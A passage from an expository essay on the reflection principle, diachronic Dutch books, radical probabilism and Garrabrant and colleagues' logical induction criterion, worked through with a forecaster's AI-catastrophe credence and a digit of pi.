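The bets show a mismatch between today's credence and the expected later one, but not that today's credence should change. David Christensen made this point in 1991 with an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone certain that she will take LSQ this afternoon is also certain that she will be 99% confident this evening. Under the reflection principle, she should be 99% confident now, which is plainly bad advice. She would be right not to believe that she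 can fly, even though a bookmaker could use the ticket and the contract to take almost 99 cents from her.

Christensen concluded that bets made at different times do not show that someone is irrational, because their earlier and later credences can acceptably conflict, just as two people's can. If one colleague is at 10% and another at 13.5%, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from the first and sell it to the second. Together the colleagues are certain to lose 3.5 cents, but neither has made a mistake.

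Briggs thinks this goes too far. People could not plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later selves were no more coherent with each other than two strangers are. They may change their minds, but they should not adopt a policy for doing so that makes no sense to them now. Briggs therefore keeps the reflection principle for anyone who is certain that she will condition on her evidence and that the evidence will be true. This restricted version follows from the rules of probability, given a few idealising assumptions, such as that she knows her own credences.

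Hardly anyone is that certain, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − error(r)

Here error(r) is the amount by which she now expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. It is negative if she expects r to be too low. Averaging over r, as before, gives:

present credence = expected later credence − expected error

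This separates two forecasters who both have the numbers in the variant. The first thinks she ought to be at 9% if the argument fails. Her expected error is zero, so she should be at 13.5% today. The second thinks she ought to drop to 4% if the argument fails, but predicts that she will stop at 9% because a week spent imagining catastrophes will have left her uneasy. Her error is zero at 24% and five points at 9%, so her expected error is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. That accounts for all of her expected shift, so she should stay at 10%.

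Intermediate cases are possible too. If she thinks failure should move her forecast to 6%, her expected error is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points, and her forecast today should be 11.4%. She then adopts 1.4 points of the shift she expects and ignores the rest. The bookmaker can still make 2.1 cents from her, which equals her expected error.

The forecaster cannot use Distorted Reflection to work out how large her error will be. It is an identity of the probability calculus, and Briggs compares its usefulness to that of Bayes' theorem, which expresses a difficult quantity in terms of easier ones. Briggs measures error against the probability that conditioning on future evidence would give, but a week of thought may supply no evidence. The forecaster then needs another standard, such as the probability she now thinks the argument's success or failure would support.

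Several of the cases Briggs discusses resemble what can happen during a week of thought. In one, which comes from Maher, a magician named Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that you will end up certain of whatever he says. Your credence in heads now, conditional on ending up certain of heads, should be 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 95%. You should therefore accept most of the rise from 50% to certainty, but not the last five points, which come from his eloquence. People who think about a question for a week can likewise talk themselves into more confidence than their reasons support.

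In another case, from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that she should already have lowered her credence rather than wait for the contrary evidence, because she expects that evidence to be true and expects to respond to it properly. A forecaster would be in a similar position if she knew that most careful people who spend a week on her argument find a flaw in it.

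Briggs's own example is harder to classify. A student who is agnostic about God is considering a doctorate at a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe. She is 90% confident that studying there would make her a theist. She should move towards theism now if she thinks the university would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, but not if she thinks it would lower her standards. If she thinks it would do some of each, she should move part of the way.

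Van Fraassen's critics relied heavily on cases of the first kind, in which a person foresees that her judgement will fail. Van Fraassen (1995) defends a more general form of the principle without using Dutch books, and compares most of their examples to Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his mind. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) reads the original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. On that reading LSQ is not a counterexample, but the forecaster still has to decide whether her week of thought will change her beliefs favourably.

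Briggs calls the fault that these bets expose *self-doubt* and distinguishes it from incoherence, which is holding credences that cannot all be right together. A self-doubting person suspects, perhaps with good reason, that she is incoherent or will be. The forecaster who expects to stop at 9% when she ought to reach 4% is an example. Raising her forecast on Monday would make it worse. She would do better to write down on Monday that failure should take her to 4%, and to reread the note on Friday.

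### Which bookmakers count

If a bookmaker could use logical facts that a forecaster doesn't know, he could make a Dutch book against any forecaster who is unsure of a digit of pi. The argument that the expected shift is zero therefore works only if the bookmaker neither knows nor computes more than the forecaster.

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reaches a similar restriction by asking what counts as a "guaranteed" loss. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two old names for the planet Venus. Suppose someone who doesn't know this has a credence of 0.2 that they are the same body, and accepts a bet that costs her 80 cents if they are and pays her 20 cents if they are not. She loses in every possible world, because they could not have been different bodies. But as far as she can tell she might win, so taking the bet doesn't show that she is irrational. Rescorla concludes that whether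 a loss is guaranteed should depend on what is possible from the bettor's own viewpoint. Her ignorance about Venus is empirical, but the same reasoning applies to someone who is unsure of a digit of pi.

The bookmaker who makes 3.5 cents from the forecaster meets this restriction. On Monday he uses only simple arithmetic and the probabilities she has told him, and on Friday he learns only her new credence. He doesn't need an opinion about AI or whether her argument holds. She could do the same arithmetic and see that she will lose.

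The colleague who found the flaw in her argument last year can expect to profit even in the original example, where she expects no change on average. He can sell her a ticket for 10 cents on Monday and expect to buy it back for 4 cents on Friday. He expects to make 6 cents because he has already done the work, and his profit doesn't count against her.

The line between these bookmakers depends on how much calculation we allow. The forecaster can easily multiply two percentages, but her views about her later credence might be so complicated that working out the average would take a month. A bookmaker who had spent that month would have done more calculation than she had, and she could reasonably say that she hadn't foreseen the shift. Garrabrant and colleagues make the limit on calculation exact by considering only traders whose strategies are efficiently computable.

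Rescorla also objects that the bookmaker has to know her later credence without any possibility of error. This matters most for van Fraassen's original bets, which differ slightly from the ticket and the contract. They need only one value of r at which she would not defer to her later self. Take the forecaster who expects to stop at 9% and thinks that she ought then to be at 4%. The bookmaker makes up to three bets with her:

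- On Monday he buys a $1 ticket on catastrophe from her for 4 cents, on the understanding that they cancel the sale if she doesn't end the week at 9%.
- Also on Monday, they agree that he will pay her 1.5 cents if she ends at 9% and that she will pay him 3.5 cents if she doesn't. With a 70% chance of ending at 9%, she considers this fair.
- On Friday, if she is at 9%, he sells the ticket back to her for 9 cents.

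If she ends at 9%, he makes 5 cents on the ticket and loses 1.5 cents on the side bet, which leaves him 3.5 cents ahead. If she doesn't, he also collects 3.5 cents. But if she does end at 9% and he wrongly believes that she hasn't, he never offers her the ticket back. Then, if there is no catastrophe, she keeps his 4 cents as well as the 1.5 cents from the side bet. She comes out 5.5 cents ahead, so her loss was not guaranteed.

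Rescorla argues that she may not be able to tell him her credence on Friday, because people are often wrong about their own credences. For example, a defence lawyer may convince himself that he thinks his client is innocent when he is in fact fairly sure the client is guilty. Rescorla then proves that anyone who obeys the rules of probability and always conditions on what she becomes certain of is safe from a sure loss, even if she violates the reflection principle. The proof assumes that the possible outcomes include ones in which she and the bookmaker are certain of something false. In a reply to Rescorla, *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) describes this approach as weakening both the concept of a sure loss and the assumption that people know their own minds.

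The theorem doesn't settle the forecaster's case, because it covers people who change their credences by becoming certain of one item on a fixed list, and thinking often doesn't change credences that way. The ticket and the contract also depend less on the bookmaker knowing her real credence. Both can use whatever number she announces on Friday, as long as she has agreed to buy the ticket back at that number. If she announces 24%, the bookmaker pays 24 cents and gets 24 cents back, even if her real credence is a little different. Her agreement is not a large assumption if she publishes forecasts and is willing to bet on them.

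### Radical probabilism

Demski relies on the trade with the ticket and the contract to defend *radical probabilism*, a view he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey held that someone can rationally change her credence without becoming certain of anything. On his view, someone who glimpses a cloth in dim light can rationally become 80% confident that it is red, even if she is not certain of any statement about her experience that would explain why she is at 80% and not 75%.

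The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who don't condition on their evidence. It seems to rule out Jeffrey's view, but Demski points out that the bookmaker has to know in advance how his customer will respond to each thing she might learn. If she knows this too, the bets show that her plan is faulty. But often she doesn't know, and may be unable to say, for example, what she would think of a convincing proof of a surprising theorem until she had considered it carefully. She then has no plan for the bookmaker to exploit, so the argument gives her no reason to condition. Jeffrey does not seem to have had logical uncertainty in mind, but Demski considers it the main reason to accept his view, since people who think for longer reach conclusions that they could not have planned for.

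Radical probabilism permits almost any single change of credence, apart from raising one that was zero. It still forbids a non-zero expected shift, and Demski thinks this matters more for a radical probabilist than for someone who always conditions, because she has so few other constraints. His proof uses the ticket and the contract. The bookmaker profits because she puts different prices on two things that will be worth the same to her on Friday, not because he anticipates how her credence will move.

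In Demski's view, a rational person trusts what she will believe next only if it comes from a reasoning process she considers sound. If she were about to take a psychedelic pill that would rearrange her beliefs, she would have no reason to adopt the results in advance. Demski's condition is close to Briggs's restriction and leaves the same difficulty, because people usually can't specify which ways of continuing to think are sound and which are disruptions.

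A reader of Demski's essay raised this difficulty and two objections to the bet itself. The forecaster might be able to cheat the bookmaker, because the bet is on her own later beliefs, which she can influence. The bet also assumes that she already has probabilities for what she will later believe, and a theory of limited reasoners ought to explain how she could have them.

She can't profit from cheating, because the contract payment and the ticket price cancel whatever number she arrives at. If she talks herself up to 50%, the contract pays her more, but she then has to pay 50 cents for the ticket. The other worry is less serious for someone deciding whether to act on a shift she foresees, because she must already have some expectation about her later credence to foresee it. Someone with no such expectation can't be exploited in this way, but she also has no expected shift to adopt.

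A general theory can't take these expectations for granted. Demski replied that logical induction supplies them, since it gives an explicit procedure for producing later credences and lets the reasoner assign probabilities to what they will be. The critic answered that the important results then come from logical induction, and that radical probabilism alone adds little. Demski mostly agreed, and said that he values radical probabilism largely as an easier way into the subject. He also accepted that the reasoner comes to trust a mathematically defined sequence of credences, not the computer that calculates them, since a cosmic ray could make it produce something else tomorrow.

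## The logical induction criterion

The bets in the last section count against a person only if the bookmaker knows and computes no more than she does. Garrabrant and colleagues build a theory of logical uncertainty on that restriction. They imagine a reasoner who, every day forever, posts a price for each sentence of a formal language. She must trade at those prices with any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. The criterion allows a strategy to make money from her for a while, but not to make unlimited gains while risking only a limited sum.

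### Theorems, prices and traders

The theorems come from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences Dₙ on each day n. Each list includes all the sentences on the previous one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to give sentences sensible probabilities long before they appear on the list.

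Each day she also writes down a table of prices, Pₙ. For any sentence φ, the entry Pₙ(φ) is a fraction between 0 and 1 that represents her credence in φ. It is also the price in dollars at which she will buy or sell a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if false. A *market* is a sequence of such tables, P₁, P₂, P₃, …, that a program can calculate. The definition doesn't require the prices to be coherent, so "φ" might cost 60 cents on a day when "not φ" costs 70.

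A *trader* is a strategy that produces an order for each day. The order is a formula that takes all prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The trader pays the day's price for each share it buys and receives that price for each share it sells. For example, buying three shares at 40 cents and selling two at 30 cents costs a net 60 cents. At the day's prices, the shares and cash exchanged in any order have a total value of zero to the trader.

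A trader can profit without information about which sentences are true. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, for example, it could buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one. The two shares always pay the same amount, so the trader keeps the price difference whatever φ means.

Traders must be *efficiently computable*, which means that some program writes the order for day n in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The reasoner has no such limit, so she can compute more than any trader. The polynomial limit is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would give "dumber" reasoners that run faster.

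The order must also be a continuous function of the prices, so that it never jumps when a price changes slightly. Without this requirement, a trader could make the reasoner lose money at any price she set. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader buys a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the reasoner sets the price at 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. If she sets it at 50 cents, χ is false, and the trader sells her a worthless share for 50 cents. A continuous order that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must be zero at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

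### When a trader exploits a market

To judge a trader's performance, we have to value its shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value them separately in each world that the deductive process has not ruled out. A *world* here assigns true or false to every sentence, following the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". It is *plausible* on day n if it assigns true to every sentence in Dₙ.

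Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. In some of them, a digit of pi may be both a 3 and a 7 until the process has listed enough theorems to rule this out. The reasoner doesn't have to be logically omniscient to know which worlds are plausible, because she only has to check combinations of true and false against a finite list of theorems.

A trader's *holdings* on day n are the cash and shares that result from all its orders so far. If W(φ) is 1 when φ is true in world W and 0 when it is false, the holdings are worth:

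cash + Σ (shares of φ) × W(φ)

The sum covers every sentence the trader has traded. It has one value for each day and each world that is plausible on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these values has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that its possible losses are limited to some fixed amount while its possible gains are unlimited.

The trader's gain only has to be possible, whereas a Dutch book guarantees one. Suppose the deductive process never refutes φ, but the price of φ sinks towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, without ever spending more than $1. In the plausible worlds where φ is true, the value of its holdings grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, even if nobody ever proves φ.

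The criterion is then:

**A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.**

A market that satisfies this criterion for a given deductive process is a *logical inductor* over that process. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

The criterion excludes traders whose strategies take too long to compute, and it allows any finite loss. A logical inductor may lose a million dollars to a trader, as long as the trader's total gains stay below some fixed limit.

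### A market in a digit of pi

Let S be the sentence that a particular digit far along in pi is a 7, and suppose the deductive process refutes S on day 6. The prices in this example are invented and fluctuate more than a sensible reasoner's would.

One trader deals in S and always holds between zero and one share. If the price is 10 cents or less, it buys enough to bring its holding up to one share. At 15 cents it buys half that amount, and from 20 to 40 cents it doesn't trade. At 45 cents it sells half its holding, and at 50 cents or more it sells everything. The amounts change smoothly between these prices, so the order is continuous.

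| Day | Price of S (cents) | Trade | Shares held | Cash (cents) | Worth if S is true | Worth if S is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | buys 1 | 1 | −10 | +90 | −10 |
| 2 | 30 | none | 1 | −10 | +90 | −10 |
| 3 | 45 | sells ½ | ½ | +12.5 | +62.5 | +12.5 |
| 4 | 50 | sells ½ | 0 | +37.5 | +37.5 | +37.5 |
| 5 | 15 | buys ½ | ½ | +30 | +80 | +30 |
| 6 | 30 | none | ½ | +30 | no longer plausible | +30 |

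By day 6, the trader is 30 cents ahead in every plausible world, even though its remaining half share is worthless and its trading rule didn't depend on what the digit was. It hasn't exploited the market, because its holdings have never been worth more than 90 cents. If the price stays at 30 cents, the trader will never trade again and its gain will stay at 30 cents.

A different trader would exploit this market if the price stayed there. Suppose it sells one share of S every day from day 6 onwards. S is false in every world that is still plausible, so the trader never pays anything out, and its total gain grows by 30 cents a day without limit. It doesn't need to predict when the refutation will arrive, because the criterion covers every efficiently computable strategy, including one that happens to have "day 6" written into it.

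A logical inductor must therefore bring the price of a refuted sentence to zero quickly enough that the prices on all later days add up to a finite sum. The criterion sets no deadline, so the price may still be 30 cents on the day of the refutation.

### Why every price settles down

The first trader's rule also shows why a logical inductor's price for a sentence cannot swing back and forth forever. Suppose the price kept falling below a and rising above b, where a is less than b. Let m be the midpoint of a and b, and let d be a quarter of the distance between them. The trader buys only below m − d and sells only above m + d. In the example, a is 10 cents and b is 50 cents, so m is 30 cents and d is 10 cents, and the trader buys only below 20 cents and sells only above 40 cents.

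Now count each share it holds as worth m. Every share it buys costs at least d less than that, and every share it sells brings in at least d more. Therefore, at all times:

cash + m × (shares held) ≥ d × (total shares traded so far)

On day 5 of the example, the left side is 30 + 30 × ½ = 45 cents. The trader has traded 2½ shares by then, so the right side is 25 cents.

The trader never holds more than one share, so its cash is at least d × (total shares traded) − m. It never owes shares, so in every world its cash and shares together are worth at least its cash alone. It can therefore never be down by more than m, which is less than a dollar. Its holding rises to one share each time the price falls below a, and drops to zero each time the price rises above b. If the price keeps moving between the two forever, the number of shares traded grows without limit, and so does the trader's cash.

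The trader is also efficiently computable, because its order for day n repeats the same short rule for each day so far. It would therefore exploit the market. So in a logical inductor, no sentence's price can cross from below a to above b infinitely often, for any a < b, and every price converges to a limit.

Without the cap of one share, the trader might buy 10 shares while the price was low and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then 1,000. It would profit on every batch, but the amount it stood to lose would also grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

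The trader relies only on the price eventually returning, which is entirely predictable if the price swings for ever, so it doesn't forecast when the price will move. The theorem rules out endless swings unless they shrink towards zero, but it allows a single long climb from 10% to 60% or a billion swings followed by calm.

The theorem also means that the troll, who could keep a mathematician's credence swinging forever by choosing which proofs to show her, can't do the same to a logical inductor. Its credences settle whatever order the theorems arrive in, as long as a program could produce that order. The troll may still move the credences a long way before they settle.

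Garrabrant and colleagues use similar traders to show that prices converge to 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, and that the limits for two incompatible sentences add up to the limit for "one or the other". The limiting prices are therefore coherent. If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, its limit is strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise a trader could exploit the market by buying shares of it at 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, or by selling shares in the same way if the price rose towards $1.

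Coherent limits don't help much with a digit of pi, since the limiting price of S is just 0 or 1. The price before anyone has computed the digit matters more to a reasoner with limited time. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of sentences, each stating that a particular digit of pi is a 7, with digits so remote that the process settles φₙ only long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 10% if these digits look random to every trader. Digits look random in this sense if every efficient way of selecting sentences from the sequence, even one that uses the prices, yields one 7 in ten in the long run.

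The proof again uses a trader. If Pₙ(φₙ) kept falling below 9 cents, a trader could buy at those prices, holding at most one share's worth of unsettled sentences at a time. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain at least a cent per share on average, and could do so forever. The logical inductor's credence must therefore approach one tenth, which seems right for such a digit but which a coherent reasoner can't have. This assumes that pi's digits look random in this sense.

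### How the algorithm finds the prices

The criterion defines a good market but doesn't give a method for computing one. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market by simulating all the traders and setting prices at which the traders as a group have almost nothing to gain.

The algorithm first needs a list of every efficiently computable trader. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order in that time, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list, and the kth one joins the market on day k.

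Some of these traders risk large losses, which could hide another trader's gains. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm therefore makes a copy with a budget of b dollars. The copy stops trading once the original's holdings are worth −b dollars or less in any world that is plausible at the time. Until then, it scales down its orders only as much as needed to keep its losses within b dollars in every plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has a limit on its possible losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly like the original.

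Theorems affect the prices only through these budgets, apart from anything the traders work out for themselves. When the process refutes S, the worlds where S is true stop being plausible. A trader that sold S no longer needs to keep money aside in case S is true, and one that bought S is now poorer in every plausible world. The algorithm never conditions on the new theorem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that how their logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

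The algorithm then combines all the copies into a single trading firm. It multiplies every order from the copy of the kth trader with budget b by a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. These weights add up to 1, and the firm can never lose more than $2. If any trader exploited the market, the firm would too, because a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains would eventually exceed the firm's maximum loss of $2.

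Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. Suppose the firm consists of two equally weighted traders, both trading shares in one sentence at a price of x dollars. One orders 0.5 − x shares and the other orders 0.1 − x. Together they order 0.6 − 2x shares, which is zero when x is 0.3. At 30 cents, the first trader buys a fifth of a share and the second sells a fifth, so the firm makes no net trade. If the first trader had three times the weight of the second, the price would be 40 cents.

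With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. Consider a rule that adjusts a table of prices by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would order at those prices, then cutting off the result at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered))

The orders are continuous, so the rule is too. It turns every table of prices between 0 and 1 into a table of the same kind, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one table unchanged. At the prices in that table, the firm either orders none of a given sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0. None of these trades can make money, whichever world is true.

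The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, but the reasoner can only write down fractions, so the algorithm searches finite tables of fractions until it finds one where the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1. The firm therefore never exploits the market, so no efficiently computable trader does either.

### Running time and speed of convergence

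Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare the theory to Ray Solomonoff's account of ideal prediction from observations, which no computer can carry out but resembles widely used statistical methods that combine the advice of many experts. They call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and do not specify it exactly, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the tables of fractions. To check a single table, the algorithm must calculate the firm's gain for every combination of true and false among the sentences in the firm's orders. It may have to reject a vast number of tables before it finds one that works.

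The prices may also take an extremely long time to become sensible. The firm gains less than $1 and can lose at most $2 on all other copies, so the copy of the kth trader with budget b gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list and a budget of $1, this limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The trader in the convergence proof gains at least 20 cents each time the price rises from below 10 cents to above 50. If that trader were hundredth on the list, the limit would allow nearly 4 × 10³¹ such swings before the price had to settle. The actual number might be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show this.

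Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long each day's calculation takes and how soon the prices converge, but they leave measuring it to later work. They prove that no logical inductor for a theory such as Peano arithmetic can have a computable schedule for convergence. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and calculate a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of $1 if φ were provable. Running two searches side by side would then settle whether φ is provable, which no program can do for every φ. One search would look for a proof. The other would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one when the price is still too low, which would show that φ is not provable.

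If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. Either way, we would learn whether φ is provable, and no program can determine this for every sentence. The price of every provable sentence eventually rises above 99 cents and stays there, but no program can calculate, for every such sentence, a date by which this will have happened.

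## What logical inductors expect of their own later beliefs

A logical inductor's prices can move for as long as anyone runs it, and no program can calculate, for every sentence, when the price will have settled. The reasoner who sets the prices also has to price sentences about how they will move. Her algorithm is a computer program, and a theory such as Peano arithmetic can describe the output of any program. "The price of φ on day 107 is above 20 cents" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and it has a price on day 100, before anyone has run the algorithm to day 107. This lets the reasoner have expectations about her own later credences, which she needs to foresee a shift.

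Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the expected shift tends to zero, though they did not write this rule into the algorithm. In their shorter 2017 account, they explain that they designed logical inductors to meet only two requirements: a program can calculate the prices, and no bettor can exploit them in practice. The other things on their list of what a good reasoner should do follow from these two, such as expecting her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones.

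### A share in a later price

The theorems use the expected value of a number that arithmetic determines but the reasoner may not have calculated. Let X be such a number, between 0 and 1. On day n, her expected value of X, written Eₙ(X), is the average probability she assigns to the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", ..., "X > (n − 1)/n".

Suppose the forecaster in the variant starts her week of thought on day 100 and ends it on day 107. On day 100 she prices a share in the catastrophe at 10 cents, and she gives a 30% chance that the later price, X, will be 24 cents and a 70% chance that it will be 9 cents. She is certain that the nine sentences from "above 0 cents" to "above 8 cents" will be true, so they cost $1 each. The fifteen from "above 9 cents" to "above 23 cents" are true only if she ends at 24 cents, so they cost 30 cents each. The other 76 cost nothing because she is certain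 they will be false. The average price of the 100 sentences is (9 × 100 + 15 × 30) / 100 = 13.5 cents.

A trader who buys a hundredth of a share in each of these sentences pays 13.5 cents and eventually receives 24 cents or 9 cents. This bundle serves the same purpose as the contract that the bookmaker sold to the forecaster, which paid one cent for each percentage point of her later credence. The bookmaker had to propose that contract and the forecaster had to accept it, whereas a reasoner who posts a price for every sentence has already offered to trade the bundle.

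### The expected shift in the limit

A *deferral function* f gives, for each day n, a later day f(n) on which to look at the price again. Calculating f(n) must take at most polynomial time in f(n). The functions n + 7, 2n and 2ⁿ all qualify. A function that gives n + 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts, and n + 2 if it runs forever, does not qualify, because no program can calculate it. The time limit matters because a trader that takes a position on day n has to identify day f(n) when it comes. It can do this by checking whether f maps each earlier day to the current one, as long as calculating f doesn't take too many steps.

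Write m for the later day f(n), and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. This means that a program can write the sentences down quickly, even if finding out whether they are true takes far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues call the following theorem No Expected Net Update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two sides tends to zero as n grows. So on a late enough day, the price of that day's sentence nearly equals the price the reasoner expects it to have on day m. This is the rule of zero expected shift for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient and does not update her credences by conditioning.

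The theorem is a special case of another, Expected Future Expectations, which replaces the sentences with a sequence of numbers X₁, X₂, X₃, … between 0 and 1:

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

For a sentence φₙ, let Xₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is about averages, so the median of an AI timeline could still drift.

The prices may still move a lot. Let φₙ state that some remote digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that the digits look random to every trader, so that Pₙ(φₙ) is close to 10%. Let m be late enough that the reasoner has computed the digit by then. About nine in ten of these prices will have fallen by about ten percentage points, and the rest will have risen by about ninety. The reasoner's credence is almost certain to change on every question, but the expected shift on each is close to zero.

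### How a lasting drift would pay a trader

Suppose that the expected shift did not tend to zero and that the forecaster's numbers kept recurring, with φₙ priced at 10 cents and the bundle on its later price at 13.5 cents. A trader could then repeat the bookmaker's scheme by buying a share of φₙ and selling the bundle. Once the deductive process has established the price on day m and so settled the bundle, the trader is 3.5 cents ahead.

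The trader then waits for the next gap of this size. It settles each bundle before selling another, so it never has more than $1 at risk. If such gaps kept occurring forever, its gains would grow without limit, so it would exploit the market. If the expected shifts were downward, it would make the opposite trades. A full proof has to handle details such as making the orders change smoothly with the prices. The bundle may pay up to 1/n dollars more than the later price when that price falls between two of its steps, but this error shrinks as n grows.

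Garrabrant and colleagues reach the result by a shorter route, using two theorems they have already proved. The first is about the reasoner's knowledge of her current prices. In the limit, the price of a sentence matches her expected value for that price on the same day, so a share of φₙ and the bundle cost almost the same by day m. The second theorem, Preemptive Learning, extends this to day n. If the price of each φₙ is sure to reach at least 60 cents at some time after day n, then its price on day n must approach at least 60 cents, because otherwise a trader could keep buying early and selling later. The same holds for combinations of shares. A portfolio holding one share of φₙ and owing one bundle will cost about nothing on day m, so in the limit it must already cost about nothing on day n.

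Buying φₙ pushes its price up from 10 cents, and selling the bundle pushes the bundle's price down from 13.5 cents. Where the two prices meet depends on the other traders. If some of them have found good reasons to sell φₙ at anything above 10 cents, the bundle's price has to fall. As with the averaging equation, the gap alone doesn't show which number is wrong.

### Trusting the later price

A reasoner can have an expected shift of zero without trusting her later self. For example, the forecaster who was equally likely to end the week at 20% or at 0% thought that the right forecast would be 15% in the first case and 5% in the second.

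A further theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, rules this out in the limit. It multiplies both sides by a weight wₘ between 0 and 1, which some continuous formula calculates from the prices up to day m:

Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ)

Let Xₙ be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₘ be 1 if the later price is 20 cents and 0 if it is zero. For this forecaster, the left side is 0.5 × 15% = 7.5% and the right side is 0.5 × 20% = 10%. In a logical inductor, such a 2.5-point gap cannot keep recurring, even though the unweighted averages agree. A forecaster who reasons like a logical inductor therefore can't go on believing that she overreacts whenever she ends up with a high credence.

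The Self-Trust theorem applies the same idea to a threshold p. Let tₘ be a weight that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day m is p or less and 1 if the price exceeds p by at least some small margin, and that rises steadily in between. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × tₘ) ≳ p × Eₙ(tₘ)

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that tends to zero. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(tₘ) gives a looser version that is easier to read:

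P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The reasoner gives φ a probability of at least 95% on the supposition that she will later put it above 95%, even if she now thinks φ unlikely. This is close to van Fraassen's reflection principle, but that principle supposes a later credence of exactly r rather than one above a threshold.

The division is reliable only if the reasoner gives herself a reasonable chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to ending up above 95%. The left side should then be at least 0.95 of a percentage point. If it is half a point lower, at 0.45, her credence in φ given that she crosses the threshold is only 45%. Dividing by 1% has turned an error of half a point into one of fifty points. If the chance of crossing stays at 1%, the error disappears in the limit. If that chance also tends to zero, the theorem sets no lower bound on her trust in the later credence.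 The theorem therefore helps least with large changes of mind that she considers very unlikely.

### Sentences about the later price

For some sentences, a reasoner should not defer to her later self. Using a standard construction in logic, which Gödel used, one can write a sentence φₙ that is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day m is below 50 cents". If she supposes that the price on day m will be exactly 50 cents, then φₙ is false, so her credence in it on that supposition should be zero rather than the 50% that the reflection principle requires.

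A logical inductor handles this case correctly. The sentence "φₙ is true and its price on day m is at least 50 cents" contradicts itself, and the deductive process refutes it for every n, so the price of the whole sentence on day n tends to zero. This doesn't conflict with the Self-Trust theorem, which would be false with a sharp threshold but uses a sliding weight tₘ instead. With a threshold of 50 cents, the weight is zero when the price of φₙ on day m is exactly 50 cents and still tiny when that price is a little higher.

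On day m, the price of φₙ ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner who supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents gives φₙ a credence of about 50%, but one who supposes that it will be exactly 50 cents gives φₙ a very low credence. The reasoner's expected shift still tends to zero, since the price is near 50 cents on day n as well.

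A forecast that people act on can have a similar structure. If a published p(doom) of 50% or more were certain to make governments prevent the catastrophe, no published forecast that high could be right. A forecaster who expected on Monday to publish 50% on Friday would have good reason not to believe that forecast on Monday.

### What a finite record can show

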